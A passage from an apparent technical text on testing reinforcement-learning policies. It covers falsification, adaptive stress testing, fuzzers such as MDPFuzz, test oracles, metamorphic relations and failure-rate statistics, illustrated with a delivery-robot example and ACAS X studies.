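where φ is the formula and ρ is the robustness value of the trace that x produces. The search has found a failure once the value drops below zero. It uses only the inputs and the recorded outputs, so the tester doesn't need to see inside the policy or the simulator.

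General-purpose optimisation algorithms can search for failing test cases. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) mentions simulated annealing, which the falsification tool S-TaLiRo uses. Simulated annealing makes a small change to the current test case and keeps the change if the value falls. It also keeps some changes that raise the value, especially early on, so that it can leave a region where every small change raises it.

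In the earlier recording, the delivery robot passed with a robustness value of 0.1, set by its distance from the ledge. Suppose a draught pushes the robot 3 cm closer to the ledge for each unit of wind. Winds of 1, 2 and 3 units then give values of 0.07, 0.04 and 0.01. All three tests pass, but the values are falling, so it is worth trying more wind. A wind of 4 units gives −0.02, which is a failure. If the simulator has random outcomes, the tester also has to use the same random numbers in every test, because otherwise a lower value might be due to luck instead of the wind.

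Sometimes the value doesn't guide the search. The robot's value is the smaller of its ledge and dock margins, so if the ledge margin is 0.1, cutting the dock margin from 0.3 to 0.15 leaves the value at 0.1, and the search treats the change as no progress. On a wet floor, the robot's distance from the ledge stays the same until it slips, so that distance doesn't help the search find the slip. Even if falsification finds no failures, some may exist, because the search covers only some of the inputs.

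Falsification also ignores how likely a failure is. As Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming driver can always swerve into a car's lane at the last moment. No policy for the car can prevent every such collision. A search for the lowest robustness value may return this case repeatedly, although a developer would learn more from a collision that is more likely to happen.

### Searching for the most likely failure

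Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable run that ends in a failure. It does this by training a second agent, an adversary, whose actions are the disturbances in the environment, such as gusts of wind or the movements of a pedestrian. The tester supplies a model p(x | s) of how likely each disturbance x is in state s. Lee and colleagues give the adversary this reward:

| Situation | Reward |
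|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | R_E, a constant of at least 0 |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d measures how far the run was from failing |
| Any earlier step | log p(x \| s) |

Adding the logarithms of the steps' probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, and that product is the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances. The most probable failing run therefore gets the highest total reward, as intended. The distance d helps early in the search, before any run has failed, because it ranks runs higher the closer they come to failing.

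For the robot's edge policy, the adversary chooses whether the floor is wet and whether the robot slips. The only failing run needs a wet floor (probability 0.04) and a slip (0.5), so its log-probability is log 0.02 = −3.91. A dry delivery has probability 0.96 and log-probability −0.04. If R_E is 0 and a dry delivery passes 0.3 m from the ledge, it earns −0.04 − 0.3 = −0.34, which is better than −3.91, so the adversary learns to leave the floor dry. The gap between R_E and −d has to be large enough to prevent this. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) give failures a reward of 0 and impose a large penalty on runs that end without one. The penalty is 10,000 in their example, where a neural network balances a pole on a cart while the adversary pushes the cart.

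For the hall policy, the most likely failure is seven unsuccessful attempts in a row to leave the hall, with a probability of 1 in 128. Koren and colleagues note that no other failure is more likely than the one found, provided the search has found the most likely one, but they warn that it can settle on a failure that is the most likely only among similar ones.

Even correctly identifying the most likely failure does not put an upper limit on the overall failure rate. If the simulator distinguished a hundred equally likely ways to slip off the ledge, each would have a probability of only 0.0002 under the edge policy, but the robot would still fall in 2% of deliveries.

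The method needs more control over the simulator than falsification does. The tester must be able to restart it, advance it one step at a time, and read the probability of each step and whether a failure has occurred. The simulator's state can stay hidden, in which case the adversary picks a random seed for each step instead of the disturbance itself and can return to an earlier point by replaying the same seeds from the start.

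Lee and colleagues choose the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the sequences tried so far as branches of a tree. At each fork, the algorithm follows the branch with the highest

Q + c√(log N / n),

where Q is the branch's estimated total reward, N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant. The square root is larger for branches with few visits, so the search keeps returning to neglected ones. It also adds new seeds gradually. With the settings in the paper, a fork has about 25 branches after 100 visits. Once a run leaves the tree, the remaining seeds are random.

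### Near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled the pilots' turns and speed at all times, and their climbs and descents when they had no instructions. The probabilities of these maneuvers came from a model built on radar data from American airspace.

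A tree search ran 2,000 simulated flights for each of 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near collisions in 18 of the encounters. It also found them in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Random sampling, given the same computing time as the tree search, found none in two-aircraft encounters at any of the budgets tested. Nobody knows whether a near collision was possible in the encounters where the tree search found none.

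Many of the collisions depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to react to an instruction. By then the aircraft told to climb was below the other, so climbing brought them closer together. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three were told to follow the same climb rate, which left them at similar altitudes. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

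The search's ranking of failures is only as accurate as its model of the disturbances. Some collisions required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft. Real pilots are even less likely to do this than in the model, because ACAS X warns them about nearby traffic before it issues an instruction, and the simulator didn't include those warnings.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side with the same seeds and rewards the adversary when one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with the older system, TCAS. They searched 2,700 encounters for failures of ACAS X alone and 2,700 for failures of TCAS alone, and kept the ten best runs from each encounter. ACAS X alone failed in 28 runs from 10 encounters, and TCAS alone failed in 39 runs from 22 encounters. These counts are not accident rates, because the search looked for failures,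 but they agree with large simulation studies in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. An engineer could use the same comparison to find situations that a new version of a policy handles worse than the old one.

### Adversaries that can be reused

A failing test case is usually a fixed sequence of disturbances, and it may no longer cause a failure after a small change to the policy. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a pursuer that chases another agent on a grid. The pursuer traps the agent in a corner by moving up three times and left twice. The same five moves miss the agent if it starts in that corner and the pursuer starts somewhere else, and they would almost certainly miss a faster agent too.

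Qin and colleagues therefore train the pursuer as a policy that chooses each move based on both agents' positions. The tester writes one temporal-logic formula for what the tested agent must do and another for what the adversary may do. Without the second formula, the adversary could win trivially, for instance by jumping straight onto the agent's square. In a test of a driving agent, this formula might forbid the car in front from reversing on a motorway.

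The reward comes from the robustness values of the formulas, so the tester doesn't have to design one by hand. The researchers tried this on a car that follows another and on a car that lets another merge into its lane. They also identify conditions under which a trained adversary still makes the tested agent fail after the agent's starting position or dynamics change. A developer who retrains a policy every week could then reuse the same adversary instead of starting a new search each time.

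### Testing close to danger

Without a formula, a tester can still look for situations in which a wrong action leads to an unsafe state. Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a search that tries actions one after another, backtracks when it reaches an unsafe state, and stops when it reaches the goal. The search produces a reference trace that completes the task and a record of the places where it had to backtrack.

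Those places are boundary states. A state is bad if every policy that starts there eventually fails. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action there has some probability of leading to a bad state. The ledge is a boundary state for the delivery robot, because continuing can lead to a fall.

To find boundary states in a random environment, the search has to repeat each action often enough to see its rare outcomes. The formula for the number of repetitions is the same as in random testing. For 90% confidence of seeing an outcome at least once, the search needs 22 repetitions if the outcome has a 10% probability, and 114 for the robot's fall, which has a 2% probability.

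Each test replays the reference trace up to a boundary state and then lets the policy take over. This would be unfair to the robot, because the only action on the ledge is to go on, and the policy's real choice came one step earlier. Tappler and colleagues also start tests a few steps before and after each boundary state. The earlier starts would show whether the robot chooses the ledge. Another set of tests tries every short combination of actions just before the boundary state.

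The tested agents had learned to play the video game Super Mario Bros. An agent that could only run and jump to the right lost a life in about 10% of the tests at boundary states. A second agent, which had more actions to choose from, lost a life in about 38%. The second agent did best at the early boundary states, which it had met most often in training. Tests that started slightly before or after the boundary exposed failures at two places where the basic tests had found none.

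These percentages apply only to games that start in danger, so the agents would die less often in ordinary play. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training had taken several days on a computing cluster. The method needs a simulator that can replay a sequence of actions, and a task that a simple search can solve. Backtracking is feasible in a video game level but would be much harder in city traffic.

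### Predicting failures before running the policy

Another way to save time is to predict which test cases will fail and run only those. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, make the predictions from the training log. An agent usually trains in thousands of starting situations and fails in some of them. Their tool, Indago, trains a classifier to tell the failed situations from the successful ones. The classifier is a surrogate model, meaning it stands in for the slow simulator.

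One of the tasks Indago is applied to is parking a car in a lot with 20 spaces. A test case specifies the car's position and heading, the target space and the spaces already taken. Indago starts from one case, finds which of these values most affects the predicted chance of failure, changes it, and repeats. It runs the policy only on the cases with the highest predicted chance of failure. Every case must follow rules that keep the task possible, such as leaving the target space empty.

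Across three tasks (parking, humanoid walking and self-driving), Indago found 50% more failures overall than an earlier method that generated many random cases and ran those with the highest predicted chance of failure. The failing cases were also more varied, and so was the agents' behaviour in them. Both methods relied on predictions, so the gain came from Indago's better search for test cases.

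The method assumes that situations which were hard during training stay hard afterwards. That is plausible late in training, but a new agent fails almost everywhere, so its early failures are little help in predicting where the finished policy will fail. A tester also needs the log, which an outside supplier may not provide.

STARLA, the tool in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also learns to predict failures, but from whole episodes instead of starting situations. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines episodes and favours those that the predictor rates most likely to contain a failure. Recombining can produce an episode that the policy would never follow, so the paper calls an episode executable only if the policy would choose every action in it.

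To make prediction easier, STARLA treats states as the same if the agent values their actions similarly. It divides each action's estimated value by a constant d, rounds up, and groups the states whose results all match. With d = 1, a state with action values of 6.2 and 4.8 is in the same group as one with 6.9 and 4.1, because both round up to 7 and 5. A larger d gives fewer groups. The method assumes that the policy makes no random choices and selects from a limited set of separate actions, such as "left" and "right".

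On two simple control tasks, STARLA found significantly more failures than random testing with the same number of episodes. This comparison leaves out the time STARLA spends on prediction and recombination. In a fast simulator, random testing could run many more episodes in that time.

### Fuzzing and coverage

Fuzzing produces large numbers of test cases by repeatedly altering earlier ones. A fuzzer starts with a pool of cases, called seeds, then changes one slightly and runs the policy on it. If the altered case looks useful, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. Fuzzers differ mainly in their criterion for usefulness.

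Many test-generation methods reward coverage, a measure of how much of the state space the runs have visited. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where tests can miss a fault in a line of code they never run. Tappler and colleagues use coverage to produce varied game traces, then use those traces to start the agent in unfamiliar places. They score each trace on new states visited, points earned and time lost, giving new states the most weight.

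Coverage is less useful for finding failures. A robot that crosses the ledge in a thousand tests on dry floors, each time at a slightly different speed, visits thousands of new states without getting any closer to a fall.

The history of MDPFuzz, one of the best-known fuzzers for learned policies, supports this doubt. The original version used a statistical model of the states already visited to estimate how new each run was. According to Kang and colleagues, a replication study later found that simpler rules often discovered more crashes than this coverage guidance, and did so faster. Kang and colleagues therefore used the updated version in their own comparison.

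### Six methods compared

In that comparison, published in July 2026, Kang and colleagues gave random testing and five fuzzers 12 hours each in three simulators, and repeated every experiment five times. They counted only crashes in cases that a separate, more reliable policy could complete. The other four fuzzers work as follows:

- **QDFuzz** looks for failures that differ in behaviour, using features of behaviour that a person has chosen in advance.
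- **G-Model** trains a generative model on normal test cases, then adjusts it to produce cases that end in unusual states.
- **CureFuzz** favours unfamiliar situations, which it recognises by the errors of a neural network that tries to predict another network's output.
- **SeqDivFuzz** compares each run with earlier ones while it is still going, and stops it if the two are too similar.

The table gives averages over the five repetitions, with the crashes clustered by movement.

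| Method | Walker: tests | Walker: crashes | Walker: clusters | CARLA: tests | CARLA: crashes | CARLA: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 2,377 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 1,909 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 2,175 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2,380 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2,217 | 140 | 7.4 |
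| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 2.0 | 2,067 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in both simulators. It also came first in MountainCar, but only narrowly, with 5,861 crashes to random testing's 5,731. Random testing found more crashes than the other four fuzzers in MountainCar and BipedalWalker, although those fuzzers took much more effort to build. Kang and colleagues note that earlier papers often left random testing out of their comparisons.

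On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz found 123 times as many crashes as SeqDivFuzz, in large part because it ran 48 times as many tests. Each test was also about 2.5 times as likely to find a crash. SeqDivFuzz spent much of its time comparing runs, and it discarded seeds so quickly that it ran out after about eight hours. Only 1.3% of its tests found a crash, compared with 1.8% for random testing, so its choice of cases gave it no advantage.

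In CARLA, a single run takes so long that a fuzzer's own calculations add relatively little to the total time. All six methods completed about 2,000 tests, and three of the fuzzers found more crashes than random testing. The CARLA results are less certain, however, because MDPFuzz's crash count had a standard deviation of about 160 across the five repetitions. A fairly ordinary repetition could have found fewer crashes than random testing's average of 157.

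### What counts as a unique crash

Kang and colleagues call a crash unique if its starting case or its trajectory is new. Two random BipedalWalker test cases almost never match on all 15 numbers, so practically every failing run counts as a unique crash. Random testing found 8,026 unique crashes, equal to 1.8% of its tests, which is close to the policy's 1.6% failure rate on 1,000 random cases before the comparison began. The number of unique crashes is therefore roughly the number of tests multiplied by the failure rate.

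The same rule would make the delivery robot's results meaningless. If a tester ran the edge policy 10,000 times on wet floors, moving the starting point by a fraction of a millimetre each time, about 5,000 runs would end in a fall. Each would count as a unique crash, even though they would all happen because the policy takes the ledge when the floor is wet.

The way a fuzzer manages its seeds can also determine how many crashes it finds. CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 BipedalWalker crashes in every repetition. It may have stopped using each seed after one crash, in which case the crash count reflects the fuzzer's settings rather than the policy.

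MDPFuzz found 291 crashes in CARLA, which fell into 2.0 clusters on average. Random testing found 157 crashes in 6.2 clusters, and SeqDivFuzz found only 77 in 8.4 clusters. A developer who wants to know the different ways the car can crash would therefore learn more from SeqDivFuzz's crashes than from MDPFuzz's, even though there are fewer of them.

The researchers compared four BipedalWalker crashes from two clusters to check whether the clusters reflected different kinds of failure. In one cluster the robot lost its support at low speed and fell forwards, and in the other it failed to recover its balance and fell backwards. These look like different problems, but four examples are too few to show that every cluster has its own cause.

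The number of clusters is approximate. The usual method for choosing it compares each crash with its own cluster and with the nearest other cluster, so it requires at least two clusters. An average of exactly 2.0 may therefore mean that the method found no real division. Some of the averages, including SeqDivFuzz's 8.4, also varied widely between repetitions.

The number of clusters also depends on what is grouped. The researchers got 8.0 clusters when they grouped SeqDivFuzz's BipedalWalker crashes by starting case, but 2.0 when they grouped them by movement. Very different terrain apparently made the robot fall in much the same ways. A tester who measured only the variety of the test cases would have overestimated the variety of the failures.

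Kang and colleagues also report that different methods had almost no crashing start cases in common. They conclude that the methods explore different regions and that testers should combine them. Combining them is sensible, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence for it, because two methods that found the same weakness would still rarely produce identical values for all 15 or 66 numbers that define a start case.

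### Choosing a method

Random testing is a sensible place to start because it is easy to set up and gives a baseline for the other methods. If runs take a fraction of a second and a test case has only a few numbers, random testing may be enough, and MDPFuzz is the natural next step if it isn't. When runs are slow or the input space is large, guiding the search helps more, and the best method depends on what else the tester has.

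| What the tester has | Method to add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An STL formula over measured quantities | Falsification | May find only far-fetched failures |
| Step-by-step control of the simulator and probabilities for the disturbances | Adaptive stress testing | Depends on the accuracy of the probabilities |
| A formula, and a policy that changes often | A reusable adversary | Needs limits on what the adversary may do |
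| A log of training failures | A surrogate model | Early failures may mislead it |
| A simulator that can replay actions, and a task that simple search can solve | Tests from boundary states | Its failure rates apply only to dangerous starts |
| Only the starting situation and the outcome | MDPFuzz, together with QDFuzz or G-Model for variety | Its crash counts exaggerate the number of problems |

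Kang and colleagues recommend MDPFuzz for finding as many crashes as possible before a release, and G-Model for finding unusual failures in complex simulators. They suggest QDFuzz or SeqDivFuzz when developers want varied crashes for retraining. They base these recommendations on one policy in each simulator, so a short trial on the policy being tested is a good idea before a long search.

Testing the delivery robot doesn't require the more elaborate methods. Eight deliveries with the floor wet half the time would probably reveal the edge policy's failure. The hall policy misses its deadline in one delivery in 128, so 294 random deliveries have a 90% chance of including a late one. If each delivery took 18 seconds to simulate, as in CARLA, these tests would take about an hour and a half.

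## Deciding whether a failed test is the policy's fault

Test generators produce failing runs, but a failing run does not always mean that the policy did something wrong. The policy may have made a bad choice, no policy could have survived the situation, or a good choice may have had an unlucky outcome. The delivery robot can fail in all three ways:

- It takes the edge route on a wet floor and falls, although the hall was open.
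- A tester places it on the wet ledge, where the only action is to go on, and it falls.
- It takes the hall route, fails to get out seven times in a row and misses the deadline.

The robot's formula is false in all three runs, but only the fall from the edge route is a reason to change the policy. Software engineers call the difficulty of judging a test's outcome the oracle problem. When testing a policy, it is often easy to see that a run failed but much harder to tell whether the failure was avoidable.

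*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) defines avoidable failures by comparing a policy with the best possible one. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from state s, and let P\*(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s. Then s is a bug in π if P(π, s) > P\*(s). From the robot's start state, the best policy is the hall policy, which fails with probability 0.008. The edge policy fails with probability 0.02, so the start state is a bug in the edge policy. From the wet ledge, every policy fails with probability 0.5, so the wet ledge is not a bug in any of them.

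Computing P\* means solving the task optimally, which is rarely practical. Eniser and colleagues therefore also use a definition that takes less computation and fixes the simulator's random seed. A failing run is a "seed-bug" if some other policy would have succeeded with the same seed. Under this definition, even a good policy can have seed-bugs. For example, when the hall policy is late, the floor is usually dry, so the edge policy would have docked on time. The late run is then a seed-bug in the hall policy, even though no policy has a lower failure rate.

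### Four kinds of oracle

| Oracle | Reports a fault if | If the failure was unavoidable | If the failure was bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | the run violates the formula | blames the policy | blames the policy |
| Reward threshold | the total reward is too low | blames the policy | blames the policy |
| Reference policy | the policy fails a test that another policy passes | excludes the failure | may blame the policy |
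| Metamorphic relation | the policy does worse in an easier situation | excludes the failure, if the relation is true | excludes most such failures, given enough runs |

A tester can use a formula or a reward threshold to judge a single run. AgentFuzz, a tool that Kang and colleagues describe, marks an episode as failed if its total reward is below a preset number. A threshold that suits one starting situation may be out of reach from another, so some of these failures are due only to the starting situation. The other two oracles need more runs because they compare results between policies or between situations.

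### A second policy as the reference

Differential testing runs two systems on the same input and looks for different results. Kang and colleagues used it to remove impossible test cases from their comparison of fuzzers. Checking every CARLA case directly would have been impractical, because whether a trip is possible depends on many unstated constraints among the case's 66 numbers. Instead, they ran a separately trained reference policy on the same cases and counted a crash only if the reference policy completed the task.

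| Simulator | Tested policy's failure rate | Reference policy's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1.1% | 0% |
| BipedalWalker | 1.6% | 0% |
| CARLA | 7.2% | 2.5% |

These rates come from random tests. Fuzzers search for difficult cases, so the reference policies may fail more often on the cases that fuzzers find.

The check discards a failure when both policies fail. This removes impossible cases, but also faults that the two policies share. Suppose a tester trains a second delivery robot on the original reward, with its fall penalty of 5, and uses it as the reference. This robot also learns to take the edge route. If both robots run with the same random key, they fall in exactly the same tests, and the check discards every fall. If their random outcomes are independent, the reference robot crosses the wet ledge safely by luck half the time, so the check keeps about half of the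 falls. With the hall policy as the reference, the check would keep about 99% of them.

Kang and colleagues chose reference policies trained with different algorithms or methods, which makes some shared faults less likely. But a different algorithm doesn't help if both policies learned from the same faulty reward or inaccurate simulator.

The CARLA failure rates give a rough idea of how much the check could discard. If the tested policy failed every random case that the reference policy failed, the check would discard 2.5 of every 7.2 crashes, or 35%. If the two policies' failures were unrelated, it would discard 2.5% of them. The share could be higher for crashes found by fuzzers.

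The researchers call their check conservative, and it suits their purpose of comparing fuzzers without counting impossible cases. A developer who wants to find every weakness should keep the discarded crashes and examine a sample, because a fall that both robots share may be the most important one to fix.

### Using a set of policies

A test case that defeats one reference policy may still be solvable by another. Betten and colleagues developed Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), which runs every candidate case with a set of strong policies and gives it a difficulty score:

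- If at least one policy passes, the score is the share of policies that fail.
- If every policy fails, the score is 0.

With 15 policies, the highest possible score is 14/15, for a case that only one policy passes. The method also groups cases by how differently the policies behave in them and how confident the policies are about their first action. It keeps only the hardest case in each group, so the final test suite contains varied problems.

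The researchers trained more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games. They used 15 to select test cases and 20 others of similar strength to measure how hard those cases were. A policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. As a baseline, they selected solvable cases that a single policy had failed.

The selected cases were harder than the baseline in every game. When the candidates came from MDPFuzz, the average failure rate was about 5 percentage points higher in Asterix, 17 in Breakout, 10 in Seaquest and 6 in Space Invaders. A genetic algorithm that used the difficulty score to guide its search produced harder cases in most of the games. In Seaquest, the other policies failed 92% of the cases it produced with MPTCS, compared with 61% of those selected from MDPFuzz.

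The baseline results also suggest that a single reference policy may be adequate in one game and nearly useless in another. In Space Invaders, about 88% of the 20 separate policies failed cases that one policy had failed but another could solve. A reference policy picked at random from those 20 would therefore have discarded about 88% of these avoidable failures, compared with about 25% in Breakout.

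In Space Invaders, the 15 policies solved only 38% of the failures that MDPFuzz had found, so they could not confirm that the rest were solvable. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest are impossible, which is plausible because an agent may have no way to avoid losing when the game is about to end. But some may be hard cases that all 15 policies handle badly, perhaps because the policies all learned from the same reward with the same algorithm.

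Whether a case looks solvable can also depend on a single policy in the set. When the researchers kept the 2,500 hardest Asterix cases without sorting them into groups, the 20 separate policies failed 95% of the time, and one policy accounted for 91% of the passes. Without that policy, roughly nine in ten of these cases would have looked unsolvable.

Adding policies to the set increases the work proportionally, while each new policy increases the difficulty of the tests by less than the one before. The work is easier to justify if developers can reuse the tests on later policies, which is the purpose of the method. One practical flaw is that the method gives the same score to cases every policy fails and cases every policy passes. Recording the two separately would be better, since the cases every policy fails could reveal a fault in the reward.

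Each case fixes the simulator's random choices. A case counts as "solvable" if some sequence of actions passes with those choices, even if no policy could have predicted which actions would pass.

### Comparing a policy with itself

Metamorphic testing needs no second policy. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. A tester may not know the correct distance from A to B, but if every link works in both directions, the distance from B to A must be the same. If the program gives 34 one way and 31 the other, at least one answer is wrong. The rule that the two distances must be equal is an example of a metamorphic relation.

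Gross and colleagues point out that every correct program satisfies the relation, but some incorrect programs do too. For example, a program that returned 34 for every input would pass the test above.

Some relations for policies concern single actions, such as a rule that a car must slow down by 25% in rain. To write such a rule, the tester has to know how the right action changes with the situation. Eniser and colleagues avoid this by comparing outcomes. A policy that succeeds in one situation should also succeed in an easier version of it, which they call a relaxation.

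Formally, a state is easier than another if, for every policy that starts in the harder state, there is a policy for the easier state that succeeds with every random seed with which the first one does. The lowest possible failure probability is therefore no higher in the easier state. If the tested policy π fails more often in the easier state, then

P\*(easy) ≤ P\*(hard) ≤ P(π, hard) < P(π, easy).

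The first and last terms of this line show that π fails more often than necessary in the easier state, so that state is a bug. The tester can conclude this without computing P\*.

However, the relation has to be true. In the highway game that Eniser and colleagues built, the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes, so removing one can only help. In real traffic, removing a car might let others speed up and make the road more dangerous. A tester who assumed the relation held there could blame the policy for a collision that removing the car had made harder to avoid.

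### Bugs found in three games

Eniser and colleagues collect varied states by taking random steps in the game. For each state, their tool creates up to 500 harder versions, each with one small change, and runs the policy on them. It reports a bug if the policy fails less often on a harder version than on the original. The changes have to be small because the policy would probably fail on a much harder version too, and that failure would reveal nothing.

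To find seed-bugs, the tool runs the policy from each state with a fixed seed. It reports the state if the policy fails there but succeeds from a harder version of the state with the same seed. The averages below come from eight repetitions of up to 24 hours each.

| Game | What makes a state harder | Average seed-bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | another car ahead | 71.2 |
| Landing a spacecraft | higher ground | 59.1 |
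| Two-legged walking | rougher ground | 13.3 |

If the policy succeeds on a state, an extended version of the tool also tests the policy on easier versions of that state, and any failure on those is a seed-bug. The extended version found many more bugs in all three games.

The highway game was simple enough to compute the right verdicts. A perfect oracle found 79.8 seed-bugs on average, and the tool found 89% as many. Under the stricter definition, which compares failure probabilities, the tool reported 553.2 bugs and the perfect oracle 588.7. A state counts as a bug even if the policy fails there only slightly more often than necessary, so these counts don't mean that the policy failed constantly.

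In the landing game, the researchers used a search to check the states where the policy crashed and found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable. An oracle that only counted crashes would have classified every crash as the policy's fault.

### Relations computed from a model

A person had to choose the changes in those games. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) derives such changes automatically for deterministic planning problems, where a model lists every action with its effects and cost. A state is a bug if the policy fails to reach the goal from there when some plan would, or reaches it at more than the lowest possible cost.

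Before testing, a program analyses the model and computes a number D(s, t) for pairs of states, such that

D(s, t) ≤ h\*(s) − h\*(t),

where h\* is the lowest cost of reaching the goal. In other words, t is cheaper to solve than s by at least D. Suppose the policy reaches the goal from s at a cost of 10, and D is 3. The goal must then be reachable from t at a cost of 7 or less, so if the policy spends 8 from t, that state is a bug. The method works even when t is harder than s. If D is −2, the goal is reachable from t at a cost of at most 12, and spending 13 is a bug.

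The researchers based two kinds of oracle on this number. One changes a single feature of the tested state at a time and compares the policy's costs on up to ten altered states. The other stores the lowest known cost for every state tested so far and uses each new result to lower the others where possible, so a new test can reveal a bug in a state tested earlier. It can also use results from a conventional planning program. The table gives the share of tested states that each oracle reported as bugs in four of the nine types of problem.

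| Problem | States tested | Ten altered states | Remembered costs, with a short search | Remembered costs, with a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 1,966 | 11.0% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| Satellite | 740 | 42.7% | 53.1% | 58.1% |
| Storage | 1,170 | 10.8% | 25.5% | 32.6% |
| Transport | 2,797 | 25.0% | 29.3% | 35.4% |

In Gripper, the strongest oracle found bugs in about 1,650 states. Many may be minor, since a plan that costs one unit too much counts as a bug just as a failure to find a plan does. A test that compared ten altered states missed most of the bugs in Gripper and Storage, so a state that passes it may still be a bug. The method also needs a complete model of the problem, which is rarely available for a driving simulator. Eisenhut and colleagues leave random outcomes to future work.

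### Why random outcomes need a statistical test

For the delivery robot, a natural relation is that drying the floor must not lower the success rate. Suppose a newly trained policy completes 98 of 100 deliveries before the tester dries the floor, and 95 of 100 afterwards. The relation concerns the true success rates, which the runs only estimate, so the tester needs to know how large a drop chance alone could produce. Dividing the drop by its standard error, a measure of its typical random variation, gives

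(0.98 − 0.95) / √(0.98 × 0.02/100 + 0.95 × 0.05/100) = 0.03 / 0.0259 = 1.16.

If drying the floor made no difference, a drop of at least 1.16 standard errors would still occur about 12% of the time, which is too often to report a fault. A common standard is to report a drop only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which requires about 1.64 standard errors. If the tester ran 400 deliveries on each floor and got the same percentages, the drop would be 2.3 standard errors. Chance would produce a drop at least that large only about 1% of the time, so reporting a fault would be reasonable.

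Repeated comparisons need a stricter standard. If a tester compares a state with 500 harder versions at the 5% significance level, a policy with no bug can produce about 25 false reports. Dividing the 5% by 500 keeps the probability of any false report below about 5%, but the drop in success rate then has to exceed 3.7 standard errors. With success rates of 98% and 95%, reaching that threshold takes about 1,000 deliveries on each floor.

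Eniser and colleagues estimated each failure probability from 50 runs and left statistical tests to future work. Suppose the policy fails in 2% of runs from a state and from each of its 500 harder versions, and no policy could do better. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 runs from the original state fails. If one does, at least one harder version will almost certainly look safer, because each has a 36% chance of succeeding in all 50 runs. The tool would then report a bug that doesn't exist. Some of the 553 bugs reported in the highway game may be false for this reason. The total was close to the perfect oracle's, but the two oracles may have reported different states.

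Even with enough runs, the relation about drying the floor cannot expose the edge policy's fault, because the policy satisfies that relation by succeeding in half of its deliveries on wet floors and all of them on dry floors. A more useful relation is that opening a second route must not lower the success rate, because a good policy can ignore the new route. The tester wets the floor, blocks the ledge and runs ten deliveries through the hall, which will probably all succeed. The tester then opens the ledge and runs ten more, and the edge policy falls in about five of them. By Fisher's exact test, a drop from ten successes to five would occur 1.6% of the time if opening the ledge made no difference, so 20 deliveries are probably enough to show that the policy is at fault.

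## Estimating the failure rate and retesting after a repair

Twenty deliveries are enough to show that the edge policy is at fault, but not to estimate how often it will fall in the building. It falls in half of the tests on wet floors but in only 2% of ordinary deliveries. Every search for failures distorts the failure rate in a similar way. In Kang and colleagues' comparison of fuzzers, the share of BipedalWalker tests that counted as crashes ranged from 1.0% for G-Model to 5.6% for QDFuzz, although all the tools tested the same policy.

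A longer search for failures does not give a failure rate. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out that such searches tend to find a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and miss others. To estimate the rate, a tester has to sample situations at random with the same probabilities as in operation, or know exactly how the test probabilities differ and correct for the difference.

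### Runs without a failure

If each run fails with probability p, n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The edge policy therefore completes 50 ordinary deliveries without a fall 36% of the time. A tester needs 149 deliveries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

The same formula gives an upper limit on an unknown rate. Suppose the tester wants to claim that the rate is below p, and accepts a 5% risk of making the claim when it is false. If the true rate is p or higher, the probability of n clean runs is at most (1 − p)^n. Keeping this at or below 0.05 requires

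n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p).

Claiming a failure rate below 1% therefore requires 299 runs without a failure, and claiming a rate below 0.1% requires 2,995. For small p, the number of runs needed is about 3/p, so after n runs without a failure we can claim a rate below about 3/n. After fifty deliveries without a failure, for example, we can only conclude that the rate is below about 6%.

The 95% means that a policy with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the 299-run test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a policy that passed has a 95% probability of having a failure rate below 1%. That probability also depends on how common bad policies are among those the tester is likely to encounter.

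A policy that meets the requirement can still fail the test. The hall policy misses its deadline in one delivery in 128, which meets the requirement, but it has only about a 10% chance of completing 299 deliveries without a failure.

### Intervals when some runs fail

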